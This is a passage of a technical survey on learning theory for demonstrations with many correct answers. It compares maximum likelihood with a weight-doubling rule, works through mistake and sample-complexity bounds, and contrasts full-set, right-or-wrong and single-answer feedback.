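*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simple form. The target reward is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every other answer. A question can have millions of correct answers, since two proofs may differ in approach, wording or just punctuation. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question, then has to produce any one correct answer to each new question.

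When many answers are correct, a demonstration shows the learner only one of them. This is the reverse of partial-label learning, where the learner sees a whole set of labels and only one is correct.

Ordinary training follows the exact-target reading, in which the learner should reproduce the distribution of the person's answers. On the constraint reading, an answer y to a question x means only that r(x, y) = 1, so the feasible set contains every reward function in the class that assigns 1 to all the demonstrated answers.

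Joshi and colleagues argue that reproducing the distribution of answers in the training data is usually the wrong goal. To win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a system needs one complete solution to each problem, and it doesn't matter how often human contestants would have written that solution. They argue that when people disagree about the right answer, where the distribution seems more important, the system should describe the disagreement rather than pick a side at random according to how often each appears in the data.

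### Assumptions about the person and about the reward

A learner must assume something about how new questions relate to old ones in order to answer them. It can assume that the person's way of answering belongs to a known, finite class Π of policies, each of which assigns a probability to every answer to every question. Or it can assume only that the target reward belongs to a known, finite reward class R. The person can then choose among the correct answers in any way.

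Maximum likelihood works well under the assumption about the person. If Π contains the person's policy and they always answer correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best-fitting policy in Π is wrong on at most a share

6 ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

of new questions, where m is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.6%.

Joshi and colleagues show that the assumption about the reward is weaker, provided the person never gives a wrong answer:

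1. Take any finite class Π that contains the person's policy. For each policy in Π, define a reward function that accepts exactly the answers the policy gives with some probability above zero. This produces a reward class with at most |Π| members.
2. The reward function built from the person's own policy accepts only answers that the person sometimes gives. These are all correct.
3. A learner that satisfies this reward function on 99% of questions is therefore correct on at least 99% of them.

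Any method that works for every small reward class therefore also works for every small class of policies. The constructed reward function may reject correct answers that the person never uses, but this is harmless because the learner needs only one correct answer.

The argument doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and a single reward function that accepts three answers to each. Even if we count only the policies that answer each question by choosing uniformly from a nonempty subset of its accepted answers, there are 7^1000 of them, because three answers have seven nonempty subsets. For this class, the maximum-likelihood guarantee gives no useful bound until the learner has seen almost 12,000 demonstrations, or about 12 per question.

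In an extreme case, the reward class contains only one reward function, which accepts every answer. A learner can then answer perfectly without any demonstrations, but it can't copy the person. If there are 2m equally common questions and the learner sees m demonstrations, at least half of the questions are new to it. If the person chose their answer to each question by tossing a coin, the learner can only guess their answers to the new ones.

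### Two failures of maximum likelihood

Joshi and colleagues then prove that maximum likelihood can fail when only the reward class is small. Both of their examples use just two reward functions.

In one example, every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. Only 0 is correct under the strict reward r0, and both answers are correct under the permissive reward r01. The target is r0, so every demonstration is a 0. The learner looks for the most likely policy among those that always answer correctly under r0 or under r01.

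The best-fitting policy outputs 0 for every question in the training data, and its outputs for other questions don't affect the likelihood. So no policy has a higher likelihood than the one that outputs 0 for the training questions and 1 for all the others. The learner has to consider this policy because it is always correct under r01. With 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally common questions, it is right at most 1% of the time.

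However, the policy that always outputs 0 fits the data equally well, so this failure depends on how the learner breaks the tie. A neural network would probably break it correctly, since a network that has learned to output 0 for a hundred questions tends to output 0 for the next one. That success would come from how the network generalises rather than from the likelihood.

The other example has no tie. To keep the policy class as small as the reward class, the learner now considers one policy per reward function, which chooses uniformly among the answers that function accepts. There is only one question. Reward r1 accepts 100 answers, r2 accepts 101, and they share only the answer y*. The target is r2, and the person always writes y*.

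The policy for r1 gives y* a probability of 1/100, and the policy for r2 gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the policy for r1, which is right only when it outputs y*, or 1% of the time. More demonstrations widen the gap in likelihood, and after 1,000 of them this wrong policy is about 21,000 times as likely as the policy for r2.

The cause is the false assumption that people choose evenly among correct answers. If this person did, their first demonstration would almost certainly be one of the 100 answers that r1 rejects, which would rule out r1 at once. Joshi and colleagues prove that even under this false assumption, with enough demonstrations, the chosen policy gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on most questions. Here κ is the largest number of answers that any reward function accepts. For essays, κ is so large that 1/κ is close to zero, which makes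 the guarantee worthless.

### Rewards that accept too much

A demonstration rules out every reward function that rejects the demonstrated answer, but none that accept it, even if they also accept many wrong answers. No number of demonstrations can therefore rule out the permissive reward r01.

Elimination fails here whenever the reward class contains a more permissive version of the target. A learner that picks any surviving reward function and then any answer that function accepts can be wrong on nearly every new question.

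The running example has the same problem. Suppose the person is satisfied with any answer whose reward reaches some pass mark, which the learner doesn't know. The two comparisons have limited the weight w to between 0.6 and 0.714. The person now writes answer D, whose reward is 0.5 + 0.3w. The pass mark is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.3w, which is between 0.68 and 0.714.

The demonstration sets no lower limit on the pass mark, because a pass mark of zero fits every demonstration. It also doesn't narrow the range for w, since every w in the range fits the demonstration if the pass mark is low enough. So the learner can't tell whether answer B, worth about 0.6, would satisfy the person. But the learner can safely repeat D, or give any answer at least as accurate and at least as short as D.

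In both examples where maximum likelihood fails, the two reward functions accept a common answer, which is 0 in one example and y* in the other. A learner can therefore do well without choosing between the reward functions if it looks for answers that many of them accept.

### From majority vote to a weighting rule

Joshi and colleagues first analyse a learner that answers questions one at a time. After each answer, a person shows it a correct answer, which may differ from its own. Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right.

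The simplest rule is a majority vote. The learner discards every reward function that rejects a demonstrated answer. For the next question, it gives the answer that the most remaining reward functions accept. If they all accept that answer, it is correct, because the target is one of them. If no answer is acceptable to all of them, at least one rejects whatever answer the person shows, and the learner discards that reward function. Each mistake therefore removes at least one reward function from the class. The target always remains, so the learner makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes.

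This is a poor guarantee. In ordinary classification with two labels, a majority vote over a class H of classifiers makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates every classifier that voted for the wrong label, and these make up at least half of those remaining. When several answers can be correct, a reward function that rates the wrong answer as correct may also rate the person's answer as correct, in which case the demonstration doesn't eliminate it.

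A class of four reward functions is enough to show the difference. Each question has a long and a short answer, and the table lists which answers each reward function accepts. The target is r1.

| Question | r1 (target) | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | both | both | short |
| 2 | long | both | short | short |
| 3 | long | short | short | short |

On question 1, three reward functions accept the short answer and three accept the long one. Suppose ties go to the short answer. The majority rule then wrongly picks the short answer, and the person's long answer eliminates only r4. On question 2 the vote is tied at two each, the rule is wrong again, and r3 is eliminated. On question 3 the vote is tied at one each, and the rule makes its third mistake, the most the bound allows.

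The majority rule can make many mistakes even without ties. Joshi and colleagues describe a family of classes in which the wrong answer always has a clear majority. With 101 reward functions, the rule makes 50 mistakes in a row.

Their better rule gives each reward function a weight:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every reward function.
2. For each possible answer to the current question, add up the weights of the reward functions that accept it. Give the answer with the largest total.
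3. When the person shows a correct answer, set the weight of every reward function that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every reward function that accepts the person's answer but rejects the learner's.
5. Leave the other weights alone and go on to the next question.

The doubling in step 4 is what distinguishes this rule from a majority vote. It gives strict reward functions more influence each time they are outvoted, which prevents permissive ones from winning every vote. On the same three questions, again with ties going to the short answer, the rule works as follows:

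| Question | Weights of r1, r2, r3, r4 | Total for short | Total for long | Learner's answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | short (wrong) | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | long | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | long | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

After the first mistake, r1 has twice the weight of either r2 or r3, which is enough to win the next two votes. The rule makes one mistake, while the majority vote makes three.

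### Why the rule makes few mistakes

The rule makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, and the proof is short. For any one question, divide the total weight into four parts:

- a, from reward functions that accept only the learner's answer
- b, from those that accept both the learner's answer and the person's
- c, from those that accept only the person's answer
- d, from those that accept neither

The total weight is a + b + c + d before the update and b + 2c after it. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so a + b is at least b + c, which means a is at least c. Therefore b + 2c is at most a + b + c, and the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|.

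The target accepts every answer the person shows, so its weight never falls to zero. Its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes, its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the total weight. Therefore 2^M ≤ |R|, and M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million reward functions, the rule makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of the number of questions or the number of answers per question. If a reward function is a neural network with 32-bit parameters, adding one parameter multiplies |R| by up to 2³², or about four billion. This raises the rule's bound by up to 32 mistakes, but multiplies the majority vote's bound by the same factor as |R|.

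The rule also avoids both failures of maximum likelihood from the first question, before any demonstrations. The answers 0 and y* each start with a total weight of 2, and every other answer starts with at most 1.

To turn this into a method for ordinary training data, Joshi and colleagues run the rule once through the m demonstrations and save the weights it had before each one. For each new question, the system picks a saved version at random and gives that version's answer. Averaged over possible training sets, its error rate is at most log₂|R|/m. With a million reward functions and 2,000 demonstrations, this bound is about 1%. In general, no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

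### Good behaviour without a learned reward

The mistake bound holds for every reward function that fits all the demonstrations, not only for the target. The learner's answers are nearly always acceptable under all of these functions, so it can do well without identifying the true one. The weighted total it maximises is a tool for choosing answers, not an estimate of what the person wants.

This idea is older than language models. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) describes learning from an expert as a two-player game, in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward to make that policy look as bad as possible compared with the expert. As in earlier work by Abbeel and Ng, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but here the weights can't be negative, so the method assumes that more of each feature is better.

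In the running example, the opponent chooses w. Suppose the person's answers average 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and the system could produce answers that average 0.9 and 0.6. The system's answers would score 0.1 higher whatever w the opponent chooses. Abbeel and Ng's method is designed to match the person's averages, so it would miss this improvement. Syed and Schapire prove that their learner's score is at least the person's score plus the value of the game (0.1 here), up to a small error.

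Their algorithm gives each feature a weight and finds the best policy for the resulting reward. It then lowers the weights most on the features where this policy does best relative to the expert, so the features where the policy lags behind count for more in the next round. After many rounds, the algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it has found. For k features, the number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's method.

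One can apply this method to a finite reward class by treating each reward function as a feature. The weights then work much like those in the newer rule, since both methods give more influence to reward functions under which the learner is doing badly. Joshi and colleagues, who heard about this work while preparing their own, believe it would need on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator. Their rule needs on the order of log|R|/ε if the demonstrator is always right, which is about a hundred times fewer for an error of 1%, ignoring constants.

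### The price of imperfect demonstrators

Like any hard constraint, setting weights to zero removes the target for good if the person gives one wrong answer.

Joshi and colleagues therefore have a softer version for people who make mistakes, which also allows rewards between 0 and 1. For each reward function, define the shortfall of an answer as the best reward available on that question minus the reward of the answer. The new weight is

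old weight × (1 + s)^(shortfall of the learner's answer) × (1 − s)^(shortfall of the person's answer)

where s is a step size between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, a wrong demonstration halves the target's weight, and a wrong answer from the learner multiplies it by 1.5. After any number of questions, the learner's total shortfall is at most

(1 + 2s) × (the person's total shortfall) + log₂|R| / s

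A small s keeps the first term low, but makes the second one large. Suppose the person answers 10% of questions wrongly and the class has a million reward functions. With the best choice of s, the guarantee is:

| Questions | Person's mistakes | Learner's mistakes, at most | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 227 | 12.7 points |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 11,265 | 1.3 points |

When the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, a hundred times as much data makes the gap only ten times smaller, rather than a hundred times smaller as it would with a demonstrator who is always right. The number of demonstrations the learner needs to come within ε of an imperfect demonstrator therefore grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. To choose s, the learner also needs a rough estimate of how often the demonstrator is wrong.

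The learner's goal also changes to doing about as well as the person, which is a modest goal if the person is often wrong.

In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) object to how Joshi and colleagues measure success when no reward function fits all the data. They say this means judging the learner by whichever reward function accepts the most demonstrations, which may also accept many wrong answers. They propose judging the learner's answers by the sets of answers that are actually correct.

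This objection is strongest when the target is missing from the reward class. If the target is in the class, the guarantee above applies to it, since the guarantee holds for every member of the class at once. But the alternative measure is very strict. Pour and colleagues prove that under this measure, a learner that sees one correct answer per question can fall behind by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of questions, even with a class of only three hypotheses.

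### Returning two answers

Many systems can return several answers and let the user, or a program, pick the best. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that this removes the need for extra demonstrations when the demonstrator is imperfect. If a learner returns two or more answers and is scored on the best one, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with 1/ε, however bad the demonstrator is. The paper also proves that a learner that returns a single answer can't, in general, do better than 1/ε².

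The paper illustrates the difference with one question that has two possible answers, a and b. Only one is correct, and the person demonstrating gives it with probability 1/2 + 2ε. For ε = 0.01, the person is right 52% of the time. A learner that guesses is right 50% of the time, so it misses the target of coming within one point of the person's accuracy. To meet the target, a learner that returns one answer has to find out which answer the person gives more often. This takes about 1,700 demonstrations for 95% confidence, or about 170,000 if ε = 0.001. A learner that can return two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can return both.

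The general algorithm again gives each reward function a weight. With rewards of 0 or 1 and two answers per question, it works like this:

1. Choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
2. Set aside the reward functions that accept this answer, and choose the second answer to have the most weight among the rest.
3. When the person shows an answer, multiply by 1.5 the weight of every reward function that accepts it but rejects both of the learner's answers.
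4. Multiply by 0.75 the weight of every reward function that rejects the person's answer but accepts at least one of the learner's.

Let c be the total weight of the reward functions in step 3. At each of its two choices, the learner could have picked the person's answer, so its pick must have added at least as much weight as that answer would have. This still holds if we leave out the reward functions that accept both answers, so each choice adds at least c from reward functions that reject the person's answer. The weight in step 4 is therefore at least 2c. The update adds 0.5c and removes at least 0.25 × 2c = 0.5c, so the total weight never rises.

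If only the person is right on u questions and only the learner is right on v questions, the target's weight is 1.5^u × 0.75^v, which can't exceed |R|. One question of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.125, so the weight grows even when u and v are equal, and u can't get far ahead of v. With a million reward functions, the learner can never be more than 34 correct answers behind the person, however many questions there are.

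A learner with one answer can't use such lopsided steps. The weight in step 4 is only guaranteed to be at least c, so to keep the total from rising, the learner must decrease weights by as large a fraction as it increases them, for instance by multiplying them by 0.5 and 1.5. One question of each kind then multiplies the target's weight by 0.75. The target's weight therefore shrinks even when the two kinds occur equally often, and the limit on the total no longer stops the learner from falling further behind.

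Returning more than two answers helps less. With k answers, the number of demonstrations needed is in the order of

(log|R| / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

Going from 2 answers to 16 therefore cuts the part that depends on the reward class to a quarter. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test, in which a single policy must match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds under this test, but the further gain from a larger k can disappear.

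The comparison favours the learner, which is judged by the best of its answers while the person gets only one attempt. It is fair if a person or program can reliably recognise the right answer, for example by running tests on code or checking a formal proof. In the example with answers a and b, the two-answer learner hasn't learned which one is correct, so the user has to decide.

### Obstacles to using the rule

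These guarantees require a finite reward class that the engineer knows and that contains the target. It isn't obvious where such a class would come from, since pretraining a language model produces a policy, not a list of reward functions. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to derive such a list from the policy. Pour and colleagues extend the theory to infinite classes, as do Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) in a later paper, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*.

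Computation is a bigger obstacle. A direct implementation stores one weight for every reward function, and a class with two 32-bit parameters has up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ reward functions. For every question, it also has to find the answer with the largest total weight among all possible texts. The algorithm that returns several answers needs the same kind of exact search, and Chakraborty and Ma say it is unknown whether the guarantees still hold if the search is approximate.

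None of the recent papers tests its method on a language model, and Syed and Schapire's experiment used a small car-driving simulation. We therefore don't know whether a practical version of the weighting rule would beat ordinary training on demonstrations. The proofs that maximum likelihood fails use artificial policy classes, and a large network may generalise well enough to avoid those failures.

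The rule is most useful where correctness is much simpler to describe than the habits of the people who write the answers. Mathematics and programming fit this description, but engineers can often check those answers with a program, so they don't need to learn a reward. The more interesting cases have a simple standard that nobody has written down.

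## How much one correct answer reveals compared with the full set

In partial-label learning, a single label in the training data means that every other label must be wrong. Demonstrations are the reverse problem, so other answers may also be correct even when the data shows only one.

When a question can have several correct answers, a learner can't eliminate a rule just because it disagrees with the one answer shown. Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules, "always answer 0" and "always answer 1", and a person answers a question with 0. If each question has only one correct answer, the learner can discard "always answer 1". If questions can have several, 1 may be as acceptable as 0, so the learner has to keep both rules. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partial Feedback Online Learning* that demonstrations typically can't rule out any single rule of this kind. A low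 ambiguity degree, which makes elimination work in partial-label learning, doesn't help here because the problem is that correct answers are missing from the data.

### Eliminating sets of rules

Shao and colleagues address this problem by eliminating sets of rules instead of single rules. They assume that a fixed set of rules determines which answers are acceptable. Suppose annotators tag each photograph with one object, and the three rules are to tag the object closest to the centre, the largest object, and the object nearest the camera. A tag is acceptable if it follows any of these rules, and the annotator writes down just one acceptable tag.

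The learner isn't told which rules belong to the true set. It starts with every possible set and discards a set when none of its rules gives the answer the person shows. For example, the rules "always 0" and "always 1" can form three sets: each rule alone, and both together. When the person answers 0, the learner discards the set that contains only "always 1". Both remaining sets make 0 acceptable, so the learner can safely answer 0, but it can't yet tell whether 1 is also acceptable.

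The difficulty is that n rules form 2ⁿ − 1 sets. For a simple algorithm, Shao and colleagues prove a limit on mistakes that grows exponentially with n and reaches 637 for ten rules. They reduce the limit to n when there are only two possible answers. The weighting rule of Joshi and colleagues does at least as well as that lower limit with any number of possible answers. Each set of rules amounts to a reward function that accepts any answer produced by a rule in the set, so the weighting rule makes at most log₂(2ⁿ − 1) mistakes, which means at most nine for ten rules.

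Infinite classes can be much harder. One example is the class of rules "answer sin(x + c)", with one rule for each c between 0 and 2π. If every question has one correct answer, a single example leaves at most two values of c, and the learner can make at most one more mistake. Shao and colleagues show that if several answers may be acceptable and the learner sees only one of them, an adversary can make any deterministic learner fail on at least half the questions.

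### Three kinds of feedback

Hanneke and colleagues work directly with reward functions that give each answer 1 or 0. Each reward function accepts at most ℓ answers to any question, and the learner has to return one answer that the target accepts. They compare three kinds of feedback on the training questions:

- With full-set feedback, the learner sees every correct answer.
- With right-or-wrong feedback, the learner proposes an answer and finds out whether it is correct. The technical name is bandit feedback.
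- With one-answer feedback, the learner sees one correct answer, which the person may choose in any way.

In the running example, demonstrations can put an upper limit on the person's pass mark but not a lower one. The other kinds of feedback can do both. If the system offers answer B and the person rejects it, the pass mark must be above B's reward, 0.8 − 0.3w, which is at least 0.586 for the remaining weights. If the person instead looks at all four answers and marks only A, C and D as acceptable, the pass mark has the same lower limit. This also shows that C is better than B, so w must be above 0.615.

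### What the learner can learn from full sets

The Natarajan dimension measures how flexible a class is when each input has one correct label. Hanneke and colleagues adapt it, with a small change, to inputs that have a set of correct answers. They look for a group of questions and choose several sets of answers for each question, such that no answer belongs to all of that question's sets. For every way of picking one of these sets per question, some reward function in the class must accept exactly the answers in the picked set for each question. The generalised Natarajan dimension is the largest number of questions for which this is possible.

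For example, suppose there are infinitely many questions, each with possible answers 1, 2 and 3. In one class, the correct set for each question is either {1, 2} or {1, 3}, in any combination. A learner cannot learn to predict the whole set, because the sets for old questions give no information about new ones. But both sets contain 1, so the generalised dimension is 0, and the learner can give a correct answer every time by answering 1, without any training.

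If {2, 3} is also possible for each question, the three sets have no answer in common and the dimension is infinite. Seeing the full sets for a thousand questions doesn't help a learner answer the next one. If the three sets are equally likely, any answer it gives has a one in three chance of being wrong.

When the number of possible answers is finite, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from full sets exactly when its generalised dimension d is finite. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner then needs on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. Exactly the same classes are learnable from right-or-wrong feedback, but the bound on the number of examples is larger by a factor of k, the number of possible answers, because their learner guesses at random and so tests any given answer only once in k tries on average.

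### Why demonstrations depend on intersections

With one-answer feedback, by contrast, the person may show only answers that two reward functions both accept. The learner then can't tell which function is the target, so it has to find answers that satisfy both. In effect, it must learn their intersection, the reward function that accepts an answer only if both do.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of at most ℓ + 1 of its reward functions are learnable from full sets. (They define an intersection only on questions where the reward functions accept some common answer.)

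A learner can find every conflict by checking reward functions in groups of ℓ + 1. Suppose several reward functions accept no common answer to a question. Any one of them accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers, some other function in the group rejects it. That function, together with one that rejects each of its answers, forms a group of at most ℓ + 1 functions that already have no answer in common.

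This also explains why learnable intersections are enough. After some demonstrations, the learner keeps only reward functions that accept all the answers shown, so no group of these functions conflicts on those questions. If the intersections are simple enough to learn, the learner can choose which functions to keep so that groups of ℓ + 1 rarely conflict on new questions. When conflicts are rare, the learner can usually find an answer that most of the remaining functions accept. Hanneke and colleagues show that the learner can achieve a low average error under every remaining function, including the target, by randomising its answers.

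### One full set against any number of demonstrations

A class with three possible answers shows how large the difference can be. There are two kinds of target:

- Answer 1 is correct for every question, along with either 2 or 3, which varies from question to question without any pattern.
- Answers 2 and 3 are both correct for every question, and 1 never is.

The learner can tell which kind it faces from one full set. If the set contains 1, the learner can answer 1 from then on, and otherwise 2. One piece of right-or-wrong feedback is also enough if the learner proposes 1.

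Now suppose the person gives demonstrations and happens never to use answer 1:

| Question | Person's answer | Correct set if 1 is always correct | Correct set if 1 is never correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| 2 | 3 | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 3 | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
| New | not yet seen | {1, 2} or {1, 3} | {2, 3} |

Targets where answer 1 is always correct and targets where it never is both fit the demonstrations, however many there are. Suppose the chance that 1 is never correct is one third, so answering 1 on a new question has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. Answer 2 is wrong if 1 is always correct and the other correct answer is 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Answer 3 has the same chance of being wrong. With 100,000 equally common questions, a learner that has seen 1,000 demonstrations is still wrong about 33% of the time.

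The intersections explain the failure. The class has a generalised dimension of only 1, because {2, 3} can't be the correct set for one question and {1, 2} for another. But {1, 2} and {2, 3} intersect in {2}, and {1, 3} and {2, 3} intersect in {3}, so the intersections include every possible pattern of 2s and 3s, which nobody can learn from examples.

The result depends on the person never giving answer 1. If 1 were always correct and the person were equally likely to give either of the two correct answers, the chance of seeing ten demonstrations without a 1 would be 1 in 1,024. But people who have a favourite kind of answer may never give another kind, even if they would accept it.

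### The price in demonstrations

Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need far more of them than full sets of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed is at most on the order of d/ε^ℓ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is now the dimension of the intersections. They construct classes for which the exponent ℓ can't be lowered.

The exponent arises because demonstrations limit how often groups of reward functions conflict, while the learner's error depends on its best single answer. Suppose that even the best answer to a question is unacceptable to a share ν of the remaining reward functions. If we draw ℓ + 1 of these functions at random, the first accepts at most ℓ answers. We can match each of those answers with a different one of the other ℓ functions, which rejects it with probability at least ν. So the probability that no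 answer satisfies all ℓ + 1 functions is at least ν^ℓ, which can be tiny even if ν is not. To bring ν down to ε, the learner has to make such conflicts as rare as ε^ℓ. Ignoring constants and the dimension, 10,000 demonstrations bring the error down to about 1% when ℓ is 2, but only to about 10% when ℓ is 4.

In their construction for ℓ = 2, the questions are the cells of a grid with 100 rows and 100 columns, and the possible answers are 1 and 2. For each cell, a coin toss picks an answer that is correct there, and the person always shows that answer. The other answer is also correct, except that in one secret row 1 is correct only if the coin picked it, and in one secret column 2 is correct only if the coin picked it.

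The demonstrations reveal the coin tosses but nothing about the secret row and column. On a cell it hasn't seen, the learner has to guess, and it is wrong with probability 1/200, or 0.5%. It can lower its overall error only by seeing more cells. To halve the error to 0.25%, it must see half the grid, which takes about 6,900 random demonstrations.

With full sets, the learner needs about 100 examples on average to find a cell with only one correct answer. If that answer is 2, the cell is in the secret row, so the learner can answer 2 throughout that row and 1 everywhere else. If it is 1, the cell is in the secret column, so the learner can answer 1 throughout that column and 2 everywhere else. In both cases, the learner can be wrong only where the row and column cross, so the error is at most 0.01%.

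This is consistent with the earlier result that the weighting rule needs on the order of log₂|R|/ε demonstrations for a finite reward class R, however many answers are correct. That bound is large here because R is enormous. There are 2^10,000 ways for the coins to fall and 10,000 ways to choose the row and column, so log₂|R| is about 10,013. For an error of 0.25%, the bound is about 4 million demonstrations, far more than the 6,900 actually needed.

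The 1/ε rate applies when the class stays the same as ε shrinks. In the construction, a smaller ε requires a larger grid and so more coin tosses, and Hanneke and colleagues' infinite class contains grids of every size. For finite classes, the bound log₂|R|/ε is often more useful because it doesn't depend on ℓ. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct proofs, which makes 1/ε^ℓ useless.

### Counting mistakes one question at a time

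Pour and colleagues study the same gap when an adversary chooses the questions and the learner answers them one by one. For each kind of feedback, they define a dimension that equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. Their right-or-wrong feedback gives more information, since the learner also sees one correct answer each time.

In the class where answer 1 is either always or never correct, a learner that sees the full set of correct answers makes at most one mistake. It starts by answering 1 and switches to 2 if the set excludes 1. A learner that finds out whether its own answer was right can do the same. A learner that sees only demonstrations has no limit on the number of mistakes it can make.

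For a finite reward class, all three dimensions are at most log₂|R|. Pour and colleagues also show that if a learner can learn any class from demonstrations with at most M mistakes, then on the order of M/ε random demonstrations are enough to learn it, ignoring logarithmic factors. This extends the favourable rate to some infinite classes. It also implies that an adversary can force unlimited mistakes in Hanneke and colleagues' infinite class of grids, since otherwise M/ε demonstrations would be enough to learn it.

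Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback*, found that randomisation can matter even when the learner sees every full set of acceptable answers. An example from Shao and colleagues shows why. Suppose every whole number is an acceptable answer except one, which changes from question to question. An adversary who can predict the learner's answer can make it the exception every time, but a learner that picks at random from 1 to 1,000 is wrong at most once in a thousand questions on average.

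Raman and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears if the correct sets have a finite Helly number. The Helly number is finite if there is a fixed number p such that any collection of sets with no common member contains p or fewer sets that also have no common member. The argument about conflicts shows that ℓ + 1 sets are enough when each has at most ℓ answers. Randomisation therefore can't make an unlearnable class learnable from full sets when the number of correct answers per question is bounded.

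### When no reward function is right

So far, the target has been in the reward class. In the agnostic case it may not be, and the correct set for the same question may change from one occasion to the next. The usual goal is then to do almost as well as the best reward function in the class. Pour et al. and Hanneke et al. count a reward function as wrong whenever the set of answers it accepts differs at all from the correct set.

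Both show that demonstrations can fail completely here, using one question and three reward functions, which accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The person's answer is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Suppose the learner chooses 3 at least a third of the time. The correct sets could then be as follows:

| Person's answer | Correct set | If the learner answers 1 or 2 | If the learner answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
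| 1 | {1, 2} | right | wrong |
| 2 | {1, 2} | right | wrong |
| 3 | {3} | wrong | right |

Answer 3 is wrong two thirds of the time, and the other answers are each wrong one third of the time, so the learner's error rate is at least 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. The reward function that accepts {1, 2} is wrong only when the correct set is {3}, which happens one third of the time. The learner's error rate exceeds that by at least 1/9.

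Every learner must choose one of the three answers at least a third of the time, and the correct sets could be unfavourable to that answer in the same way. The demonstrations look the same in all three cases, so more of them won't help. Something like this could happen in practice if the right answer depends on a circumstance that the question doesn't mention.

Showing the learner the full set of correct answers removes the problem. Pour and colleagues give a randomised learner whose expected number of mistakes exceeds the best reward function's by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, however many times the question comes up. If the learner instead sees one correct answer and finds out whether its own was right, the excess over T questions grows at most in proportion to √(T log T) for a given class and number of possible answers, so the average excess per question shrinks to zero as T grows.

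Hanneke and colleagues also determine when agnostic learning from demonstrations is possible for classes that contain two reward functions that each accept exactly one answer to every question and never accept the same one. One requirement is that if any reward function in the class accepts only answer a to a question, every reward function that accepts several answers to that question also accepts a. For a given question, the class can therefore include a reward function that accepts only 1 and another that accepts 1 and 2, but it can't include one that accepts only 1 and another that accepts 2 and 3. Otherwise, a demonstration of 2 could mean either that 2 and 3 are both correct or that only 2 is, and the two cases can require different answers. The class must also be limited in its flexibility.

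Shao and colleagues give an even smaller example, with only the rules "always 0" and "always 1". One of the rules is always right, but no fixed set of rules determines the correct answers. After each question, the adversary shows whichever answer the learner gave the lower probability. At the end, it can choose sets of correct answers that contain every answer it showed and make one rule right every time, but make the learner wrong on at least a quarter of the questions on average. For learners that see the full set of correct answers after each question, by contrast, Raman and colleagues prove that if a randomised learner can learn a class when some rule is always right, it can also learn the class when none is.

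### What to ask people for

These results favour feedback that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Asking for every correct answer can be practical, because a person can sometimes describe a large set briefly. Raman and colleagues give the example of ranking, where a user marks the relevant items and any ranking that puts those items first is correct. If three items in a list of ten are relevant, the user identifies 30,240 correct rankings by marking those three.

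Nobody can list all the good essays on a topic, so for free text the practical choice is to have people judge the system's own answers. Pour and colleagues note that language model users may already give this feedback when they indicate whether a reply is acceptable. Comparisons can't replace these judgments, because someone who prefers one answer to another may find both acceptable, or neither.

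The theory doesn't establish how many judgements a language model would need. Hanneke and colleagues' bound has a factor of k, which is enormous for free text because k is the number of possible texts. But this factor comes from guessing uniformly at random, and a trained model can propose plausible answers instead.

Demonstrations are still useful for finding good answers. But an engineer who already has many demonstrations will probably learn more by asking about answers the demonstrators never use than by collecting more demonstrations. In the class where answer 1 is either always or never correct, asking once whether 1 is acceptable determines which is true, and no number of demonstrations that never use 1 can do that.

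## Asking people what is wrong instead of what is right

Someone who can't tell which answer is right may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but be sure that it isn't heart disease. A label that names a wrong class is called a complementary label, and it leaves all the other classes as candidates. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) proposed learning from such labels because they are easier to collect, since an annotator who only has to name a wrong class doesn't need to search a long list for the right one.

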